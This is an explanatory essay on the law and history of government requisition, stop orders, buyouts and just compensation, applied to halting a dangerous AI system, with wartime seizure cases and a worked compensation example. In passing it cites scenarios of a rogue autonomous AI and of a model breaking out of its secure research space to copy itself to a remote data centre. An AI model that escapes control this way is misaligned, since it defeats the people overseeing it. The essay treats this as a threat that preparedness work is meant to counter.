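# Emergency Requisition and Seizure of Private Facilities, with Just Compensation, as a Way to Halt a Dangerous AI System

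## What it means to requisition a facility, and what stopping an AI system requires

Requisition is a state's compulsory taking of private property, or of its temporary use, for an urgent public need. Armies once requisitioned horses and lodgings, and in the twentieth century governments requisitioned ships, railways, mines and factories. The United States alone carried out more than fifty domestic seizures during the Second World War, according to EBSCO's reference article *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*. Seizure is a looser term for taking possession or operating control of a facility, whether or not the law allows it.

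A government might want to requisition an AI company's facilities in an emergency. The most capable AI systems mostly belong to private firms and run in private data centres, so officials who judged one dangerous would have to act on property the state does not own. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two examples of such an emergency: a rogue autonomous AI running in a data centre, and a malicious actor using an AI for a large cyberattack.

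Officials would have three broad options. They could requisition the system or the building it runs in. They could issue a stop order, which lets the owner keep the system but forbids using or offering it. Or they could negotiate a buyout, a purchase on terms the owner accepts, even if under pressure. Two questions apply to each option and to every historical case, namely what authority the state has and who pays. The answer to one does not settle the other. The 1952 seizure of the American steel mills failed on authority, because the U.S. Supreme Court found neither a statute nor a constitutional power behind it. A Kansas brewer in the 1880s lost most of the value of a brewery to a valid law and received no compensation.

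### Taking property and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution ends with the words "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The rule is meant to keep the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens", a Supreme Court phrase quoted in Justia's *Just Compensation*. A government act that falls under the clause is called a taking. If an act is not a taking, the clause gives the owner no claim to money, however much the owner has lost, which is why so much of the litigation is about which acts count as takings.

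The Takings Clause does not itself grant a power to take property. The Supreme Court inferred one in 1875, reasoning that a duty to pay for takings implies a right to take on payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). Lawyers call this power eminent domain, and its most familiar use is for roads. Suppose the federal government needs a strip of farmland for an interstate highway and the farmer will not sell. If the state has asked for help, cannot get the land in time itself and agrees to share the cost, the Secretary of Transportation can file a declaration of taking in court. The government may take possession on filing, and the price can be settled later.

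So possession can be quick, but the Secretary is acting under a statute that sets its own conditions. This is typical, because an official generally needs a specific law to use the government's power of eminent domain. The "public use" requirement is much less of an obstacle, since courts defer heavily to legislatures on what qualifies. Halting a dangerous AI system very probably would.

Sometimes the government takes property without filing anything, and the owner has to sue. Most such claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but generally cannot order the government to leave. An owner who wants the facility back has to sue in a different court, and probably has to argue instead that the officials had no authority to take it.

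A requisition can take title, meaning full ownership, or only temporary use. Under *Title 46* of the U.S. Code, which covers shipping, the Secretary of Transportation may take either from a ship's owner once the president has proclaimed that national defence makes it advisable. If the Secretary takes only the use, the owner is offered a charter at a rate the Secretary considers just. If the owner disputes the amount, the government advances 75 per cent of its own figure and the owner can sue for more. The price may not include any rise in value caused by the emergency.

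Just compensation is usually fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. That measure is harder to apply to temporary takings, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) shows. In November 1942 the US government asked a court for the use of a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and the Army moved in the next day. It kept most of the 180 employees, with one of the three brothers who owned the firm as operating manager, and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. A jury set the rent at $70,000 a year and awarded a further $45,776 for damage beyond ordinary wear. But the laundry had also lost its regular customers, and the lower courts refused to compensate the owners for that loss because the Army had no use for the customers.

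The Supreme Court reversed, five votes to four. It held that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not what the taker gained, so the government owed whatever a buyer would have paid for the temporary use of that customer base. The four dissenters thought it absurd to charge the Army for something it never used. Their objection is relevant to AI because a government that takes over a model to switch it off also gains nothing it could sell. Under the majority's reasoning, that alone would not reduce the compensation owed.

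The majority also reasoned that the government owed the owners for lost customers because the taking was temporary, and they could not move their business while they waited to get their plant back. Had the government taken the building permanently, the owners could have moved and kept their customers, and the government would not have owed them for that loss.

### Forbidding a use, and buying an owner out

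The police power is the state's power to restrict harmful uses of property, normally without paying for the loss. The classic example is *Mugler v. Kansas*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1887. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Kansas for $10,000 in 1877, when brewing was legal. Kansas then prohibited the manufacture of alcoholic drink, and the parties agreed that the building was worth at most $2,500 for any other use. Mugler got no compensation. The Court held that a ban on using property in a way that injures the community's health, morals or safety is not a taking, because the owner keeps the property and may still use it for any lawful purpose. It also reasoned that Kansas had not promised to allow breweries forever by allowing them in 1877.

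A government typically uses this power on a particular business by issuing a stop order. When a health inspector closes a restaurant kitchen over rats, for example, the restaurateur still owns the kitchen but may not cook in it. Under the Kansas law, a court could similarly order the brewer to stop, with fines and jail for disobedience, or, after finding a nuisance, send the sheriff to take possession, shut the place and destroy the liquor. The Court upheld the whole scheme but required clear evidence before any injunction.

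The Supreme Court has qualified *Mugler* since. In 1922 it accepted that a regulation which "goes too far" is a taking, and since 1978 it has weighed a rule's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's act. It has become much stricter about physical intrusion. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1982 case in which the Court found a taking in a law that made landlords accept about one and a half cubic feet of cable-television equipment on their buildings. In 2021 the Court found another in a state rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Stationing government guards inside a data centre therefore looks more like a taking than sending a letter that orders the same machines off, even if the owner loses the same amount of money.

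Property in this sense can include trade secrets as well as land and machinery. In a 1984 case about pesticide companies, the Court held that the government's disclosure of data it had promised to keep confidential could amount to taking a trade secret. That seems the closest precedent for taking the files that make up a secret AI model, though the match is imperfect because a model, unlike pesticide data, can also act.

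A negotiated buyout avoids most of this law. For example, a homeowner in the path of a new road may accept the city's offer because the alternative is condemnation. Since the owner has agreed to the price, there is normally nothing left to litigate, and the officials need only the authority and money to buy. Statutes often authorize both purchase and compulsory taking, so owners know the government can take their property if negotiations fail. The shipping law lets the Secretary "requisition or purchase", and the Second War Powers Act of 1942, the law behind the Omaha laundry case, let the U.S. armed services acquire property either by purchase or through a court.

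### The parts of an AI system

A brewery is one building. An AI system is spread over several things, which may have different owners and sit in different countries.

The central part of an AI system is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Data centres supply the computing power, and the developer may own them or rent space in them. Customers reach the model through an online service, and the June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline concerned this part of the system. A training run is the long computation that produces new weights, so a government might need to stop one before the dangerous system fully exists. The staff also matter because they know where the copies are, hold the passwords and could build the system again.

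| Part | Requisition | Stop order | Negotiated buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and copies | The state takes the files, or the machines that store them | The owner keeps the files but may not run, share or move them | The owner hands over or deletes its copies and promises to keep none |
| Data centres | The state takes the building, the chips and the power supply | The operator must switch off the machines or refuse the customer | The state buys the site or the computing contract |
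| Online service | The state controls the servers and disconnects users | The company must withdraw access | The company agrees to close the service |
| Training run | The run ends when the state takes the chips and cuts the power; saved partial weights may survive | The developer must halt the run and not restart it | The developer sells or gives up the project |
| Staff | Little direct reach, since a requisition takes property and not labour | Employees may not do the forbidden work for the company | Contracts can pay staff to stay and help, or to keep away from rivals |

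Barnett and colleagues distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference, which means running a finished model. They point out that once a dangerous model exists, measures aimed at training become much less relevant and the problem is controlling where the model runs. They consider shutting it down fairly straightforward technically if it runs only in data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could do so if it has spread across personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research in that case include cutting parts of the electrical grid. They judge that controls at the data centre face no technological hurdles, while controls on consumer computers lack even working prototypes.

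All three routes in the table act on an owner or a place, which makes them weak against stolen weights. A thief is not bound by a buyout and will ignore a stop order, and requisitioning the original machines does nothing to the stolen copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists protecting weights among the things a government must do before an emergency, since a leak or theft could significantly undermine its ability to respond. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company's safety teams fear that the model itself will soon be able to break out of its secure research space and copy itself to a remote data centre.

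The distinction from the Omaha laundry case also applies here. A government that permanently takes only a data centre leaves the developer free to continue elsewhere, and moving a model to rented chips is much easier than moving a laundry. To prevent that, officials would also have to order that the model not be run anywhere, or take its weights.

Staff pose a different problem, because a government can take a company's computers but may well need the engineers' willing help to find every backup. Even in wartime, when the U.S. Congress (1943) made it a crime to encourage a strike in a plant under government control, it provided that nobody broke the law merely by stopping work.

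### Seizing to run and seizing to stop

In most historical seizures, the government took over a plant that had stopped or was about to stop because it wanted the plant running, which is the opposite of the aim considered here. President Roosevelt used wartime seizures to keep war production going through labour unrest, as the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes, and the statutes closely reflect that purpose.

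Under the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, the president could seize a plant only after finding that a strike or other labour disturbance had interrupted its operation, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort, and that seizure was necessary "to insure the operation" of the plant. The government had to return the plant within sixty days of production recovering to its earlier level. That law has expired, but two similar ones remain in force. In war, or when war is imminent, *Title 10* of the U.S. Code allows the government to take immediate possession of a factory if its owner refuses to fill a government order for arms or necessary military supplies, or to do so at a reasonable price. *Title 50* lets the president, whether or not there is a war, order goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If a firm refuses or fails to fill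 such an order, the president can take its plant and operate it to produce what the government requires. Both laws entitle the owner to a fair rental.

The trigger in each case is a failure to produce, and a company whose AI system is running well has not failed to produce anything. Officials might try to create a trigger by ordering something the company is certain to refuse, but even then Title 50 gives them the power to operate the plant, and only a bold reading would let them leave it idle. A government that wants to stop a system therefore has to look for authority elsewhere.

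Whether the government owes compensation also depends on why it takes the property. The Army owed rent for the Omaha laundry because it wanted to use the plant, which nobody claimed was dangerous. When a government stops a system because it is harmful, it can invoke *Mugler* and argue that it owes nothing. The lawsuit then depends on whether the harm was real, which experts may dispute for a new AI system. The government would also weaken its case if it seized a model as dangerous and then kept using it, since that begins to look like ordinary public use, which requires compensation.

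Running a seized plant takes skill, and wartime officials relied on the people already there. In one seizure order, Roosevelt directed the Secretary of War to leave the managers to their work "to the maximum degree possible". Such a seizure is mostly a success if the factory resumes at 90 per cent of its old output. Switching machines off to stop a dangerous AI model takes less skill, but it has to be complete, because stopping 90 per cent of the copies may achieve very little.

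Delay also does more harm when the aim is to stop an AI system. When the government condemned the use of industrial space held by General Motors on 8 June 1942, a court granted possession the same day, but the space was not ready until 19 June because the company had to remove its goods and dismantle its fittings, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recorded. The eleven days were an inconvenience to a government that wanted storage space, but a model that can copy itself, or that someone else can copy, could spread to many other places in that time.

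It is also unclear when a seizure to halt an AI system would end. The natural end point under the 1943 law was the return of normal production, but a halt has no end point until someone either destroys the system or shows that it is safe to restart. If the government holds the facility under a temporary requisition in the meantime, it keeps owing rent.

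## Wartime takeovers of American industry and what the owners were paid

During the two world wars, the US government took temporary control of railways, coal mines, factories and a mail-order retailer, and each time it had to settle what it owed the owner. Congress set a formula for compensating the railways. With most other businesses, the government took control first and argued about compensation afterwards, sometimes for years. Three of those disputes reached the Supreme Court between 1945 and 1951, and the rulings are the main American precedents on compensation for a temporary takeover.

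### The railways, 1917–1920

The takeover of the railways is an especially orderly example of a lawful seizure. In August 1916 Congress used a sentence in an Army funding act to empower the president, in time of war, to take possession of any transport system through the Secretary of War. The United States entered the First World War the following April. A committee of railway executives tried to coordinate the lines voluntarily, but it could not share out earnings, and some companies lost money by following its orders. On 26 December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson proclaimed that the government would control the railways from noon on the 28th. The United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919) reprints the proclamation and Wilson's explanation of it.

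Wilson appointed William McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, as custodian, with the additional title of Director General of Railroads. Under the proclamation, the companies' boards, officers and employees kept running the railroads in their companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise, so he did not need soldiers or a new workforce. His orders overrode federal and state regulators. He filled the regional posts with experienced railway managers and told them to set aside their loyalty to their own companies, according to Financial History (2024). From a small office in Washington, he directed some 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers (figures from *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*).

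Payment came next. Wilson had promised investors that each railway would receive its average income from before the takeover, and the U.S. Congress turned the promise into law in the Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918, almost three months after the government took possession. The Act let the president agree an annual payment with each company, up to its average operating income over the three years ending 30 June 1917:

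maximum annual payment = (income in year 1 + income in year 2 + income in year 3) ÷ 3

A railway that had earned $9 million, $12 million and $15 million could therefore receive up to $12 million a year, however much traffic it carried during the war. The government kept any income above that sum. The agreed figure for the Northern Pacific, a large line, was $30,130,068.81 a year, as Judge Williams recorded in a later lawsuit.

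If a railway company rejected the government's offer of compensation, the president could pay it up to 90 per cent of the estimated amount while the dispute continued. Three referees would hear the claim, and if they did not settle it, either side could go to the Court of Claims. The government owed 6 per cent interest on any unpaid balance. The agreements also had to provide for returning each railway in substantially as good repair as before. In exchange, no company could raise its dividend above the usual rate without the president's approval. Congress set aside a $500 million revolving fund for these arrangements.

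The government returned the railways on 1 March 1920, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. A few years later, Time magazine reported an estimate that Director General James Davis had prepared for President Coolidge, which showed that the government had spent $1,123.5 million more than it took in over 26 months of operation. Taxpayers bore that loss, while the owners kept their pre-war income. The government had also guaranteed the companies' earnings for six months after the return, which cost a further $536 million, and the railways were claiming another $768 million for poor maintenance.

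A formula like this helps in an emergency because owners know roughly what they will receive, which gives them less reason to resist, and the government can act without first valuing the business. But it suits a mature business with steady earnings. A young AI company might have lost money for three years, making its average zero or less. The 1918 Act had an exception for companies whose base years were plainly unrepresentative, for instance because recent investment had not yet paid off or because of "undeveloped or abnormal conditions". The president could agree to whatever sum seemed just for those companies, so the formula would probably give little guidance for an AI developer.

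### Seizure as a way to enforce orders

Counts of Second World War seizures vary with what the author includes. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, report more than four dozen seizures during labour disputes. John Blackman's history of presidential seizures in such disputes lists 71, but not all date from that war. President Truman seized 28 industrial properties between April 1945 and August 1946, according to the Independent Institute, so seizures continued for a year after the fighting stopped.

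Most of these seizures happened in the same way. The National War Labor Board, a federal agency that settled labour disputes, ordered the company and the union to accept certain terms. If either refused, the board referred the case to the president, who signed an executive order for a government department to take over the plant. An officer then arrived with the order, and managers willing to cooperate kept their jobs.

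The legal basis for the seizures varied. Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a table of seizures to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel case. It lists eight labour seizures between June 1941 and June 1943, and the president's order cited no statute in any of them. After Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943, most orders cited that Act or section 9 of the Selective Service Act of 1940, the military draft law, which the 1943 Act had amended. For railways and lorry firms, Roosevelt relied on the same sentence of a 1916 law that Wilson had used. The seizures also varied widely in length. The government held an electricity company in Cleveland for two days in January 1945 and the Toledo, Peoria and Western Railroad for three and a half years.

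The government often took over plants to restart production, but the US Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, describes several cases where production was not the real concern. In November 1943 the Army took over leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, which were processing leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. An official in the Army's labour branch wrote at the time that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such", and explained that it wanted to show that nobody could defy the War Labor Board.

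The S. A. Woods Company of Boston is an even clearer case of the government taking a productive plant because its owner would not obey. The company made artillery shells and woodworking machinery, and in August 1942 it refused a board order to accept three union demands. The workers had not gone on strike, and the shell plant was in full production when the Army arrived. The Army probably prevented a strike, since the union had held back only because the board promised to enforce its order. The Woods case is closer than the strike cases to that of an AI company refusing to switch off a profitable system, but the Woods order was one of the eight that cited no statute.

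The Woods managers would not help run the plant either. The president and vice president held a controlling share of the company, so the Army could not press the board to replace them, as it had at an aircraft-parts maker the year before. Instead, the Army brought in the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, to run the factory for the rest of the war. The arrangement worked, but the Army never repeated it. The Army could soon buy shells elsewhere for less, but it stayed until August 1945, partly because officials thought closing the plant would damage the government's labour policy.

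The case of Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker, shows the risk of replacing managers. Production returned to normal soon after the Army took over in 1941, and the government handed the company back under a new president. Within three months it had fallen behind again, and output improved only when the old management regained control.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

The best-known uncooperative owner was Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward. By 1943 the company had about 600 stores, 78,000 employees and two-fifths of the American mail-order trade, according to Waxman and Weitzman. Avery detested unions. The War Labor Board ordered him to extend a contract with the union at the company's Chicago warehouse, but he refused, and the workers went on strike on 12 April 1944.

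In *Executive Order 9438*, Roosevelt (1944) declared that the dispute was interrupting the company's operations and would unduly impede the war effort, and told the Secretary of Commerce to take over the Chicago facilities. An official went to Avery's office the next day, but Avery would not give way. On 27 April, Attorney General Francis Biddle had two soldiers carry Avery, who was nearly 70, out of the building, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the removal. A Gallup poll found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The seizure also gave the government little control, because Avery could still manage most of the business by telephone. The government left in less than two weeks, after the union won a new election.

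The company's lawyers had a serious argument that the 1943 Act did not apply to Montgomery Ward, because it covered plants, mines and facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining" and the company mostly sold goods. Biddle answered that the company had called itself essential to the war when it asked for tens of thousands of priority ratings, which gave it special access to scarce supplies. He argued that it could not claim to be essential only when doing so was profitable.

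When the government seized the company again in December 1944, this time in nine cities, a federal district court ruled the seizure unlawful but let the Army stay while the government appealed. A divided appeals court reversed the ruling in June 1945, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The Supreme Court never decided the point, because the government returned the property on 18 October 1945, the day before its response to the Court was due. An AI company could similarly argue that a seizure law written for factories does not cover it, and its argument would perhaps be stronger, since the company seized in 1944 at least handled physical goods.

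The Army had prepared better the second time. According to Time's *The Army's Here Again*, Major General Joseph Byron politely handed Avery the president's order, and nobody was carried out. But the managers still refused to help. The Army had to take charge of the company's records, dismiss store managers and senior supervisors, and seize several more sites that had no part in the dispute but that the others needed in order to operate. It also did not impose most of the union's terms while the case was in court, for fear of damaging the government's position.

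Time reported that the Army said it had paid out $1.2 million more than it had collected from the business. Montgomery Ward gave the Army a cheque for $719,320 and kept the remaining $480,680, which it claimed for lost goodwill, extra record-keeping and wage rises. The company also refused to pay the occupation's other costs of $450,000, mainly for the officers, soldiers and civilians who ran it. The owner thus set its own compensation by withholding money, and the government had to decide whether to sue.

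According to the Army's history, most of the union's demands were in effect by October 1945, but *Time* described the occupation as a failure because Avery cancelled the union terms as soon as the Army left. Both accounts are probably right, since the seizure changed the company only while the government was there. That would be a serious weakness in a seizure meant to halt an AI system, because an unwilling owner could restart the system after getting the machines back.

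### The rent for a building in use

The Supreme Court never decided Montgomery Ward's damages claim, but it did decide claims from other owners. The first came from General Motors. As the previous section described, the Army took over the company's Chicago warehouse in June 1942. General Motors had a twenty-year lease on the building and used it to store and distribute car parts. The Army wanted 93,000 square feet for about a year.

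At the trial, the government's expert valued the space at 35 cents per square foot a year and General Motors' experts at 43 cents. The jury chose about 40 cents, which came to $38,597.86. The company was still paying its own landlord roughly $40,000 a year for the same space. It also offered to prove that moving out had cost more than $46,000 and that it had lost more than $31,000 in fixtures and equipment, but the trial judge excluded the evidence.

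The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that the case should be retried. If the government owed only the long-term rent of an empty building, it could take any property for a series of short periods and pay a small fraction of the harm it did. The Court therefore based compensation on the rent a long-term tenant would have charged a temporary occupier in the open market. A tenant who had to empty a full warehouse and later move back in would charge more than the ordinary rate, so General Motors could use its moving costs as evidence of that higher rent. The government separately owed it for the fixtures it had damaged or destroyed. The Court excluded compensation for lost goodwill and injury to the business.

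Justice William Douglas disagreed about the moving costs. The government does not pay them when it takes a building permanently, and Douglas thought that only Congress should change that. It seems odd that an owner can recover moving costs after losing a building for a year but not after losing it forever. The majority answered that an owner displaced temporarily is not free to move for good, because they still have a lease to pay and a building to return to.

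### Customers, skill and the value of a going concern

Four years later, the Court made the government pay for the Omaha laundry's lost customers, which reopened the question of goodwill. The dissenters objected that this contradicted the General Motors ruling, and they seem to have been right about goodwill.

The U.S. Supreme Court also held that the government owes an owner only for value that could pass to another owner. It therefore does not have to pay for the extra value an owner places on a property because of an unusual need for it or an attachment to it. For property that people rarely sell, courts may consider other evidence of what others would pay, including what the property is worth to its owner. That exception could matter for AI models, since developers usually sell access to a model and hardly ever the model itself.

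The laundry's owners had asked instead for the difference between the property's market value when the Army took it and its value when the Army returned it. The Court rejected this measure because property prices might have stayed level or risen in the meantime, and the owner would then receive nothing for years of lost use. It approved the rent the jury had awarded, $252,000 for the whole occupation, which covered taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the physical assets.

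That left the customers. The Court called this part of the business its going-concern value: what effective management and years of soliciting customers add to the land, buildings and machines. One way to estimate it is to subtract an ordinary return on the physical assets from the business's actual earnings:

yearly going-concern value = yearly earnings − (ordinary rate of return × value of physical assets)

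The laundry had earned an average of $39,375 a year. Its owners valued the physical property at about $650,000, which implied a return of about 6 per cent. If that was an ordinary return, the customers had added nothing to the earnings. The government's experts valued the property at $455,000 and $433,500, which implied a return of about 9 per cent. A 6 per cent return on $455,000 would be $27,300, leaving about $12,000 a year attributable to the customers and management. Each side's valuation of the property therefore undermined its own argument about the business. The Court did not choose between the valuations, and it would not assume that 6 per cent was the lowest ordinary return.

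The ruling limited compensation in two ways. The government owed only for its temporary control of the customer base, so compensation was based on what the customers would have contributed during the occupation and did not increase if some never came back. The owners also had to prove with solid evidence that a buyer would have paid anything for the customer base. A claim for customers can therefore fail completely, whereas a landowner can assume that a court will find some value in the land. Justice Wiley Rutledge, whose vote was needed for the majority, supported the result but warned that theoretically sound rules might prove unworkable in court.

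### Who bears the losses while the government is in charge

A business can also lose money while the government is running it. Pewee Coal, a small mining company, lost $36,128.96 between May and October 1943, when the government held most of the nation's coal mines to prevent a strike. Very little had changed at the mine. Judge Whitaker (1950) noted in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* that the government appointed the company's own president as operating manager, with instructions to keep selling coal as before.

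In 1951, all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the government's argument that it had not really taken the mines. Officials had ordered every mine to fly the American flag and display placards reading "United States Property", and had made the managers agree to act as the government's agents. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the main opinion, saw no reason to treat these measures as a pretence. The same would probably apply if officials took light control of an AI company, leaving the staff in place but directing their work. If the government says it has taken possession, it is likely to owe compensation.

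The justices disagreed about the compensation. The Court of Claims had awarded only $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government control. This was mostly the cost of following the War Labor Board's directions to increase the miners' holiday allowance and refund charges such as lamp rentals. Pewee had not appealed for more, so the Supreme Court only had to decide whether that award should stand.

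Black and three others thought the government should bear all the losses of a business it takes over, just as it is normally entitled to the profits. They did not think it mattered that Pewee might have lost more if left alone. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote for the award but rejected that principle, which could be ruinous if the government had to rescue railways with long records of losses. He would have made the government pay only for losses its own actions had caused. The other four justices would have awarded nothing. They relied on a First World War railway case in which the company received no compensation because federal control had not left it worse off. They also saw no proof that the wage concessions had harmed Pewee, since it might have had to make them anyway.

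Reed's view is the safer guide, because Black's broader rule had only four votes. The two views would often give the same result for a halted AI system. If officials switch off a profitable model while the company keeps paying its staff, the government has caused the loss under either view. The results would differ if the company was already losing money, because Reed would subtract from the compensation the losses it would have had anyway.

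### Prices that the state itself has changed

Wartime demand raises prices, and the government is often the main buyer, so paying the market price can mean paying for an increase that its own emergency caused. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court considered a steam tug that the government had requisitioned in New York in 1942, when its own need for tugs had made them scarce. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the owner could not collect the part of the market price that came from the government's special demand, but could still benefit from an ordinary rise in the market. The two are difficult to separate in practice, and they would be difficult to separate for AI chips in an emergency, when private companies and the state might all be looking for spare machines.

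Price controls can also limit compensation. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned 760,000 pounds of pepper from a trading company. The legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound, but the Court of Claims awarded 15 cents, partly because the owner could have kept the pepper until price controls ended. In 1950 the Supreme Court decided that the legal maximum was enough, because a valid law already limited what the owner could get for the pepper and requisition did not entitle the owner to more.

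Britain went further when it nationalised the bank Northern Rock. The bank had run short of funding in September 2007 and survived on loans from the Bank of England. In February 2008 Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, and the Treasury took all the shares the next day. The Act required the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its financial support and would provide no more. A Treasury order also required the valuer to treat the bank as unable to continue in business. On those assumptions the valuer, Andrew Caldwell, found the shares worthless, and the shareholders received nothing.

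The shareholders argued that the bank was solvent, that its assets secured the loans, and that the state was taking a business that might later make a profit. The Court of Appeal in London rejected their claim in 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights did the same in 2012. The courts reasoned that the state had lent the money to protect the banking system and that the shareholders had no right to that support, so the state did not have to pay them for the value the support created.

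A government could try something similar with a dangerous AI system by telling the valuer to assume that the state had banned it. Nobody would pay to use a banned model, so its price would fall to almost nothing. The data centre would keep most of its value if it could run other work. A company with large debts and no other product might be worth nothing to its shareholders, much like Northern Rock.

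The comparison with Northern Rock is weaker than it looks, because Northern Rock depended on public money and the valuer only had to assume that money was withdrawn. An AI company with paying customers has value without state support. To value it at nothing, the valuer would have to assume a new prohibition. If the power to prohibit a business were enough to justify that assumption, governments could seize almost any regulated business without paying for it.

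American courts would probably resist such an instruction. In 1893 the Supreme Court considered a law under which the government was to buy a lock and dam on the Monongahela River without paying for the owner's right to collect tolls there. It held that Congress could decide to take the property but could not dictate how compensation was measured, and that the government had to pay for the right to collect tolls. In 1961 the Court also said that the government may not profit from a fall in value caused by its own plan to take the property.

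The pepper case suggests that a valid ban already covering every system of the same kind might work instead. A court could treat that ban as a fact about the property, without any special assumption. If officials announced a ban on the morning of the seizure and aimed it at one company, it would look much more like an attempt to lower the price. The government would have to show that it would have banned the system anyway and that it could have done so without paying. The cases on closed and destroyed property address the question of payment.

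### A 30-day seizure with invented numbers

Suppose a company owns a data centre and uses it to run an AI model for paying customers. The state seizes the data centre and the model for 30 days and switches the model off. In a normal 30 days, customers pay $100 million and running costs, such as power and salaries, are $55 million, which leaves $45 million. On a long lease, the data centre alone would rent for $30 million per 30 days. The model and its customers add the other $15 million.

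The company is growing quickly. In the last three financial years it had an operating loss of $120 million, then operating profits of $120 million and $360 million. Its average over the three years was a profit of $120 million a year.

The seizure also forces the company to spend $8 million moving unrelated work to rented machines and back, and the state's technicians damage $2 million of equipment. The company keeps paying salaries and other costs of $25 million while the model is off. Some customers leave for good, which reduces the value of the business by another $40 million.

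| Rule | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Railway formula of 1918 | One month of the three-year average ($10m), plus repairs ($2m) | $12 million |
| Long-term rent of an empty building, which the Court rejected in *General Motors* | Rent only | $30 million |
| *General Motors* | Rent ($30m), moving costs ($8m) and damage ($2m) | $40 million |
| *Kimball Laundry* | As above, plus what the model and customers would have added ($15m) | $55 million |
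| *Kimball Laundry* with Black's rule in *Pewee Coal* | As above, plus continuing costs ($25m) | $80 million |
| The owner's whole loss | As above, plus customers who never return ($40m) | $120 million |

The railway formula gives the lowest figure because the early loss cancels out the second year's profit, so a fast-growing company would fight it. Under that system, the state would also have to cover the $25 million of continuing costs, as it covered the railways' deficits. The *General Motors* figure assumes that a temporary occupier would have agreed to a rent that included the full cost of moving. The $15 million under *Kimball Laundry* depends on convincing a court that a buyer would have paid for it, and no court has combined that ruling with *Pewee Coal* in this way.

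If other companies and the state both sought machines because of the emergency, the market rent might rise from $30 million to $45 million. Under the tug case, the owner could not claim the part of that increase caused by the state's own demand.

A ban would change the result much more. If a valid law had prohibited the model before the seizure, the company could not claim the $15 million, and on Reed's view it could not claim the $25 million either, since it would have had those costs anyway. It could still recover $40 million for the data centre, which it might have used for something else. If the law had required the whole site to stay switched off for those 30 days, the company could not have used it anyway, and the state might owe only the $2 million for damaged equipment.

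## The 1952 steel seizure and the limits of presidential power

In 1952 the American steel companies argued that the government had no right to take their mills at all, whereas the owners in the wartime compensation cases had mostly argued about how much it owed them. The Supreme Court agreed with the steel companies, and lawyers still start from that case when they ask whether a president can seize private property without a law that allows it.

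### From a wage dispute to a seizure

In late 1951 the United States was fighting in Korea and controlling wages and prices to hold down inflation. The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire on 31 December, and the union and the companies could not agree on new ones. On 22 December President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union postponed its strike. The board recommended terms on 20 March 1952, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. Truman later told Congress that only a large increase in steel prices would have satisfied the companies, and that such an increase would have wrecked the price controls. The union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

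A few hours before the strike deadline, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the company presidents by telegram as operating managers for the United States, so little changed inside the mills. But the order also let Sawyer set wages, and the companies feared that he would grant the union's demands at their expense. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said it could choose a different course, but Congress took no action.

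Three companies went to court that same day. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Judge Holtzoff (1952) refused a restraining order, partly because the managers were still in place. On 29 April, another judge of the same court, Pine (1952), ruled in the same case that the seizure was illegal. The government's lawyers had argued that the president had the power to meet any emergency and that no court could review whether one existed. Pine replied that even the strike would do the public less harm than accepting such a claim.

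Pine's injunctions took effect on 30 April, and the court of appeals suspended them the same day by five votes to four. The Supreme Court agreed on 3 May to hear the case, and on 2 June it ruled for the companies, six to three. By then the government had held the mills for 55 days.

The steelworkers walked out as soon as they heard the ruling. On 10 June Truman asked Congress for the power to seize the mills, but Congress asked him to use the existing strike law instead, and he refused. The strike ended on 24 July, after 53 days, on terms close to those the union had sought in the spring.

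### The laws Truman did not use

The strike law was the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over Truman's veto. It let the president ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to 80 days, and it left the property with its owners. The government's lawyers argued that Truman had already secured a longer delay, 99 days, by referring the dispute to the board. Truman also did not want to force steelworkers to keep working without a contract when they had already done so voluntarily for 100 days.

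Two other laws did allow the government to take property. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let it condemn a plant through the courts, but its lawyers called this "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress later let the Act's requisition title lapse. The Selective Service Act of 1948 also let the government seize a plant that refused or failed to fill a defence order, a power now in Title 50.

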